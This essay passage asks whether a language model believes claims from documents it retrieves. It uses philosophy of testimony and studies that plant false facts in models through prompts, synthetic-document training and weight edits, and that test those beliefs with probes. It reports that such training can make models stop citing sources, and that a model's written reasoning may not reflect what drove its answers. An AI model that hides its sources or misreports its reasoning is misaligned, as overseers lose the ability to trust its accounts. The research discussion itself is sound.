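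The two chatbots that failed explained the news away. ChatGPT suggested that sensational headlines and misinformation on social media had confused the user, and Perplexity likewise blamed misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. This resembles monitoring for defeaters, since the user's question presupposed an event and the chatbots offered reasons to distrust whoever had reported it. But the training data of the ChatGPT version that Wired used ended in September 2024, so the lack of any record of the event in January 2026 was no evidence against it. The model treated that lack as proof that nothing had happened, which is a particularly bad form of undue attachment to stored knowledge.

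The fault seems to have come before the system weighed any documents. When the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, put the same question to ChatGPT on January 5, the chatbot searched the web this time and answered correctly. In CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), the center argues that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the difference was probably whether the system searched. Perplexity's spokesman gave a related explanation, that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and used less computing on it. The comparison between ChatGPT's two answers isn't perfect, since far more coverage existed two days later, but CJR's account fits the facts better than the idea that ChatGPT could not learn about events after its training.

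Once ChatGPT had search results, it accepted the news it had denied, so its attachment to stored knowledge was not the kind of resistance to documents that Jeripity Venkata measured. Even before searching, a model that can tell today's date and roughly when its training ended has good reason not to deny a recent event.

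## Whether a belief taken from a document is the model's own

In 1690, John Locke wrote that having other people's opinions floating in our brains makes us no more knowing, even if the opinions happen to be true. He compared them to fairy money, which is gold in the giver's hand but turns to leaves and dust when the borrower tries to use it. He added that nobody ever thought Aristotle a knowing man for blindly repeating someone else's beliefs. Locke's complaint seems to apply easily to a language model that reads a reporter's article and announces that a bridge is closed.

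A model that takes a belief from a document relies on what others have written, and nearly everybody relies on others in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a vast number of our beliefs arise through testimony. Burnyeat, in *How do I know?*, attributes to Plato the view that jurors cannot know who committed a crime they didn't witness, even if the witnesses have told them the truth. If only eyewitnesses can know that an event happened, nobody today knows that Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon.

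Locke's passage is about philosophy and the sciences, where a reader can often work through the reasoning herself. Elsewhere he treated testimony as a respectable basis for probable belief. A model that finds a theorem on a web page can trust it or check the proof, and Locke would presumably have given the model credit only for checking. But some claims, such as a report that a bridge is closed, have no proof for the model to check.

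Locke was also talking about knowledge, and people believe many things they don't know, so two questions about the model remain even if he was right. Does the model believe the bridge is closed, or does it only register that a page says so? If it does believe this, can a belief that came entirely from a reporter be the model's own?

### Believing a claim and believing that someone made it

Sperber (1997), in *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs*, describes a simple mind as having a database. An animal acts on whatever is in its database as if it were true, so when "a cat is approaching" enters a mouse's database, the mouse runs. Humans have a database too, and Sperber calls the beliefs in it intuitive. People use these beliefs freely as premises, without having to think about where they came from. In a later post on Cognition and Culture, *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on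 believing*, Sperber adds that people experience intuitive beliefs as plain knowledge of fact. We can check what a model uses as a premise, but not whether it experiences that premise as knowledge.

People can also represent what others think or say. In Sperber's example, a traveler asks a railway employee when the last Sunday train to Oxford leaves and is told 11:45. She has an intuitive belief that the employee, who can be trusted on such matters, said 11:45. She also has what Sperber calls a reflective belief that the train leaves at 11:45, which is a belief embedded in another belief that supports it. She may then store the departure time separately, a step Sperber calls disquoting, and months later she may remember the time but not the employee.

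A belief can contain a claim that the believer doesn't accept. For example, someone can believe that Peter thinks the Earth is flat without believing that the Earth is flat.

A model that reads the *Herald* might therefore register only that the paper reported a closure. It might also register that the paper is reliable about closures, or it might treat the bridge as closed. Sperber would count either of the last two as believing that the bridge is closed. This makes the original question less clear-cut, because a reader can believe something by believing that a trustworthy page says it.

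Sperber denies that people disquote everything they trust. His best evidence comes from claims they only half understand. A girl called Lisa thinks "Sun" is the name of one object, but her science teacher says that there are millions of suns. She believes him and can work out that there must be many Sun-like things, but she can't yet store the claim in her own terms. A model would be in the same position if it read a notice saying that the bridge was under a "Tier 4 restriction", a category the city invented after the model's training ended. The model could repeat the phrase and infer that some restriction applies, but it wouldn't know whether bicycles can cross, so it would do better to keep the phrase in quotation marks.

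Models have sometimes failed to distinguish "someone believes this" from "this is true". *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested fifteen models with 500 true sentences and 500 false variants. One template was "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", to which the answer is always yes. The models answered correctly 92.1 percent of the time when p was true and 54.4 percent when it was false. When the false belief belonged to someone called James or Mary, they were right 80.7 percent of the time. When a user told GPT-4o that she believed knuckle cracking causes arthritis, it answered that nobody could determine whether she believed this.

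A web page is more like James than like the user, so the better of the two scores is the relevant one. Even by that score, about one answer in five was wrong on a question that requires no knowledge of the subject. Some of the first-person errors may have a more innocent explanation, since a person who asks "Do I believe that?" could be inviting a correction. All fifteen models are also old now.

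Newer evidence suggests that a model can go along with a claim while still attributing it to its source. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by putting false facts inside a labeled block in the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions. When the unmodified model went along with a fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source, either in its answer or in its written reasoning. In one set of tests, it followed the fact in 30 percent of its responses, but followed it without mentioning the source in only 8 percent.

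### Taking someone's word and keeping one's own judgment

The *Introduction* to a collection on epistemic autonomy quotes Elizabeth Fricker's description of a supposedly ideal person who "takes no one else's word for anything" and accepts only what she has found out for herself. Fricker thinks this would be a poor way to live. In "Testimony and Epistemic Autonomy" (2006), she argues that people with limited time and skills do better to accept the word of someone better placed to know, provided they recognize that the speaker is better placed and have no equally good testimony against it. A hearer who defers in this way still governs her own beliefs, because she judges for herself whom to trust and on what.

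The reporter was at the barriers, where the model could not have been. If the model recognizes that, and the city's website doesn't contradict her, the model is still using its own judgment when it accepts her word. The same is true of the woman across town with the newspaper.

Tanesini, in *Intellectual Autonomy and Its Vices*, also rejects total self-reliance, and proposes that a belief is a person's own if she is answerable for it. To be answerable, she must be able to weigh reasons for the belief and reasons for believing something else. A follower whose guru has indoctrinated her may recite excellent reasons for his teachings, but she can no longer consider that he might be wrong, so the beliefs aren't hers. A person can own a belief she holds merely because someone else said it, as long as she could consider reasons not to trust the speaker.

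A bad belief can still be one's own. Tanesini's sailor judges poorly when she sets out without consulting the forecast, but the judgment is hers. By the same standard, a model's belief that the bridge is closed could be careless and still be its own. The belief could also be accurate without being its own if the model, like Lackey's infatuated Quinn, would have accepted anything its source said.

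These ideas suggest five tests for the model's state after it reads the article:

- whether the model states the claim without attributing it to the page
- whether it uses the claim in further inference and action
- whether the claim persists after the page is gone
- whether the model revises it when it meets counterevidence
- whether the model can answer for it

The first four mostly help decide whether the model believes the bridge is closed. Being able to answer for the claim matters more to whether the belief is its own.

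### Use without attribution

A speaker who says "The bridge is closed" commits to more than one who says "According to the *Herald*, the bridge is closed". This difference might seem to suggest that a model believes what it states without attribution and only reports what it attributes to a source.

Whether a model states a claim plainly or attributes it to a source is weak evidence of whether the belief is its own. When Sperber's traveler tells her companion "It is at 11:45", she doesn't mention the railway employee, but Sperber thinks she is speaking on the employee's authority. A plain statement can therefore express a belief that the speaker still holds on someone else's authority. Attribution needn't signal doubt, either. Search products cite sources because their developers want them to, and historians cite sources for things they are certain of.

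Developers can also train a model to stop attributing facts to their source. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B to treat any fact in the labeled block as something it already knew. They wrote articles, textbook passages and other documents that took various false facts for granted, and trained the model on each document with the relevant fact in the block. Then they tested it on facts it had not seen. The unmodified model acted on such a fact without mentioning the source in 9 percent of its answers to simple questions. This rose to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000.

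In a further stage, they rewarded the model for acting as if a fact were true without mentioning the prompt. They warn that this may have taught the model to stop mentioning the source without changing how much it believes the fact. Anyone who trained a search assistant to write confident prose without citations would have the same problem.

The model remembered the source of news better than that of other material. Even after both kinds of training, it kept attributing facts to the prompt when they concerned events that happened after its original training data ended. Sutradhar and Roger's explanation is that the model had no other source of knowledge about these events. This morning's bridge closure is also an event of this kind.

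### Inference and action

If the model takes the bridge to be closed, the closure should affect its answers to questions that don't mention it. Asked how long an ambulance from the north bank would need to reach the hospital, the model should include the detour. There is a simple constraint on its probabilities too. A closed bridge means that the number 12 bus can't cross it, so

P(the bus can't cross) ≥ P(the bridge is closed).

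A model that puts the closure at 0.95 and the bus's difficulty at 0.3 has accepted a sentence without connecting it to much else.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested such connections in Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open model from Meta. One of their false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They gave the model each fact by putting it in a persuasive system prompt, editing the weights directly, or training the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Then they asked the model for things like code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment.

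Direct editing worked badly, but the prompt and the training both worked well, and the model applied the false temperature even to questions several steps removed from it. The exceptions were mostly absurd claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. A retrieved page resembles the prompt in this experiment because both reach the model through its context window. But a web page might have less influence, because a system prompt has the developer's authority and these prompts were the most convincing of twenty.

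However, people also draw consequences from things they don't believe. A novelist who closes a bridge in chapter two has to send her fictional ambulance the long way round in chapter three, but she will still drive across the real bridge herself. Action outside the story is therefore better evidence of belief than inference is. A model that describes a bridge as closed but then routes a real delivery van across it has probably not taken the closure as a fact.

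### Persistence after the page is gone

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measures both what a model says it believes and which tools it chooses to use. The paper defines a belief shift in what a model says as a change from

p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c),

where x is a question, y is an answer, c is the context that has built up, and ∅ means that there is no such context. The context can come from someone who is trying to persuade the model, or from material that it reads in the course of its own research.

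Such a shift ends if the software clears the context completely. In that case, c becomes ∅ and the model, unlike a person who has put down a newspaper, returns to the probabilities it started with.

Requiring beliefs to last would be too strict. A cook who glances at a timer believes that four minutes remain, even if she won't remember this tomorrow. But she would still believe it for a little while if someone covered the timer. Whether the model is worse off than the cook depends on whether its context window counts as memory or as part of its surroundings. Clearing the window is like making the model forget if the window is memory, but if it is more like a sheet of paper in front of the model, the model only ever had the information by looking at the sheet.

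When the model writes "the bridge is closed" in its notes and later loses access to the article, it has in effect adopted the reporter's claim as its own, whether or not it ever decided to trust her. If the *Herald* withdraws the story the next day, nothing connects the withdrawal to the note. A note that read "*Herald*, 8 a.m.: bridge closed" would be less convenient but much easier to correct.

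### Notebooks and search indexes

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in "The Extended Mind" (1998) that a person's beliefs can partly consist of writing outside her head. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. He wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers say Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

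In "The Extended Mind", Clark and Chalmers don't count all written information as part of a person's beliefs. Otto's notebook is a constant in his life, its contents are directly available to him, he automatically endorses what he finds there, and he consciously endorsed each entry in the past. A model has several things that one could compare to a notebook.

| Condition | Search index | Context window | Model's saved notes |
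|---|---|---|---|
| Constantly there | Only if the tool is on and the model decides to search | For one conversation | If the software loads them every time |
| Directly available | No, the model needs a good query and a favorable ranking | Yes | Usually |
| Automatically endorsed | No, if the model is careful | Not for search results | Often |
| Endorsed in the past | No | Only what the model itself wrote | In a loose sense |

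The search index does badly on Clark and Chalmers's criteria for extended belief. Strangers wrote its contents, and the model has never seen most of them, so it can't have endorsed them in the past. Clark and Chalmers had doubts about requiring past endorsement, but dropping that requirement still wouldn't make the index part of what the model believes. Some web pages list a bridge as open while others list it as closed, so a model whose beliefs included the whole index would believe both.

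Automatic endorsement is an awkward condition to apply to a source that other people can write in. Otto can reasonably trust his notebook because he wrote the entries himself. A model that trusted search results in the same way would meet the condition, but it would be gullible.

A model's saved notes come closest to being its own beliefs. If the model reads them at the start of every session and acts on them without rechecking, they work much as the notebook does for Otto. Otto can trust old entries more safely than the model can, because a museum's location seldom changes, while a note that a bridge is closed becomes false when the bridge reopens. Nobody doubts that Otto has a mind for the notebook to extend, but it is less clear that a model has beliefs, and his case can show where they might be only if it does.

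### Revision under counterevidence

Suppose a model reads an article saying that a bridge is closed, and the city later announces that the bridge reopened at noon. If the model believed the article, it should change its answer about the bridge, cancel the detour and stop warning people about the bus.

Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson (2023) think that some language models adjust their beliefs to fit together and to fit new evidence well enough to count as epistemic agents. They trained small models on artificial texts, worked out the models' degrees of belief, and measured how badly these violated the rules of probability and logic. The models were inconsistent at first. After further training on texts they had generated themselves, they became more coherent and could revise related beliefs in response to new evidence. This gives some support to the idea that a language model can have a system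 of beliefs and not just a stock of sentences. It gives less support to the idea that a model can make a claim from a search result its own, because Betz and Richardson's models adjusted their beliefs through extra training, while a model with a search tool has to do so while reading.

Slocum and colleagues also challenged models that they had given false facts. They told a model that it had learned something false and should answer from what it actually believed, asked it to find the errors in a passage that repeated the false fact, and had a second model argue with it for four turns. Models that had been given the fact only in a prompt often gave it up. Models trained on the synthetic documents mostly kept it, unless it was absurd, and some tried to persuade the other model. Giving a trained model more time to think made almost no difference. Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting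 does not change what a model really believes.

These results can also be read in the prompted model's favor. It had one prompt supporting 450°F and, presumably, a great many recipes in its training data supporting 350°F. It dropped the 450°F claim when someone pointed out the contradictions, as a sensible person would if she had read the claim in a leaflet. The trained model defended a false claim against good arguments. If beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence, it isn't obvious that the trained model is the better believer.

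A model that gives up a belief when challenged may be yielding to pressure or to testimony. Sutradhar and Roger used a conversation in which the user first asks whether the model is sure, and then reports having checked authoritative references that state the opposite. The question is only pressure, but the report is testimony, and it may be reasonable to yield to it. Because they counted a belief as held only if it survived both challenges, their figures don't show which one the models yielded to.

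A fairer test for the bridge would separate a challenge without evidence from new evidence. If the resident just asks "Are you sure?", the model should keep saying that the bridge is closed, perhaps adding that the article is from this morning. If she pastes in the city's announcement, it should stop saying so. The experiments on conflicting documents suggest that some current models can drop a claim they took from a document, since just warning them that the document might contain errors made them return to their stored answers. But those were facts the models already knew, and a model has no stored answer about today's closure.

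### Answering for the claim

If the resident also asks the model why it thinks the bridge is closed, the model could reply that a reporter saw barriers at eight o'clock and that the traffic count fell to zero. If she asks whether the bridge might have reopened, it could say that the article is six hours old and offer to search again. This looks like weighing reasons for and against a claim, which is what Tanesini requires. She does not require beliefs about one's own beliefs, so a model can't fail merely because it lacks insight into itself.

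It is harder to tell whether the model really weighs the reasons. Sutradhar and Roger point out that the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its answer. People also invent reasons after the fact, but with a model an experimenter can check by changing the reasons. If the model's written reason for trusting an article is that the article is recent, she can give the model the same article with last year's date. If the model is just as confident as before, it was not relying on the date.

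Tanesini's guru follower fails because she can't take an alternative seriously. Some models have the opposite fault and take every alternative seriously as soon as a user suggests it. Suppose a model fluently defends the claim that the bridge is closed, then defends the claim that it is open just as fluently because the resident disliked the first answer. That model can entertain alternatives, but it doesn't seem to have a judgment of its own for its answers to reflect.

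Any answerability the model has for a claim may also last only as long as the conversation. If the resident comes back the next day to complain that the bridge was open after all, she will usually be talking to a model that has no record of the conversation. She can paste in the old exchange, and the model can then assess it, but so could any other reader.

Tanesini denies that being treated as answerable by others is what makes a belief one's own, because a thinker with no contact with anyone could still be answerable to herself. So the common habit of treating models as instruments, rather than holding them answerable, doesn't settle whether a belief is the model's own. She does think such treatment determines whether speakers can serve as informants, people who invite others to trust them. Speakers who aren't treated as answerable become mere sources of information. Arguments that machines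 can't be morally responsible don't settle the question either, because Tanesini distinguishes moral responsibility from the epistemic kind she has in mind.

### Whether the model only continues the text

A skeptic can accept every result so far and deny that the model believes anything. On this reading, the model continues the text it has been given. If a local paper in that text reports that a bridge is closed and someone then asks about the bridge, the continuation usually treats it as closed. Texts like this also mention detours, follow corrections, and include reasons when someone asks for them. We should therefore expect a very good predictor of what believers write to pass the five tests, and better performance would only show better prediction. Sutradhar and Roger concede the central point that we can't tell from behavior whether a model believes a fact or has learned to go along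 with it.

The usual reply is that "predicting text" describes the model's task but not how the model does it. Someone hired to finish other people's sentences about the bridge would do it better if she kept track of whether the bridge was open. The skeptic can grant this and still say that keeping track of something in order to predict text isn't believing it, much as Hofweber and colleagues argue about models without further training. To make progress on this disagreement, we have to examine how the model works internally.

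Slocum and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers trained to distinguish true statements from false ones by a model's internal activity. Ordinary probes, trained on general knowledge, classified most of the false facts as true, whether the model had them from a prompt or from training. They also classified the correct versions as false. A stricter probe, which searched for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and truths, detected most of the false facts. It missed only the most plausible of those learned from synthetic documents, including all the invented events from after the model's original training. Slocum and colleagues caution that a detectable difference may not mean disbelief, because the probe might be detecting a quirk of the synthetic documents.

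Sutradhar and Roger used a different tool, the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that reads likely words off a model's middle layers. They counted words such as "false" and "wrong". In the unmodified Qwen model, these words appeared much more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. The input for this comparison also included answers written by a retrained version of the model, so the words might have been a response to those answers rather than to the fact. But the results were similar when the input was only the prompt.

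So Slocum's ordinary probes classified a false fact in a prompt as true, while the lens showed it as false. The studies used models of very different sizes, and a persuasive prompt may affect a model more than a bare statement in a labeled block. The instruments may also be less consistent than they seem. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent information as factual at the start of a conversation and as not factual by the end, or the reverse. This happened with information relevant to the conversation, while representations of general knowledge mostly stayed the same. It could mean that the model's belief changed, or that the pattern researchers had identified with factuality had come to represent something else, such as what is true within the conversation.

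The lens result is still hard for the skeptic to explain. If the model merely continued whatever it was given, it is unclear why signs of falsehood would appear inside it when the prompt presents the claim as a fact. The skeptic can answer that false statements in print often appear with the word "false", and that the model is predicting that word. But the prompt didn't identify the statement as false, so the model must have identified it using what it learned in training. That begins to look like having a view about the matter. The view is that the document is wrong, however, so the result doesn't support the claim that models believe what they retrieve.

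The model could not have formed such a view about the bridge, because its training contains no information about this morning. An experimenter could still give it the reporter's article twice, once as a search result and once as the opening of a short story, and ask it each time to send a real van across the river. If the model sends the van on the detour only when the article is a search result, it has used the article much as a human dispatcher would. The skeptic would then have to explain what the dispatcher's belief involves beyond using the article in this way.
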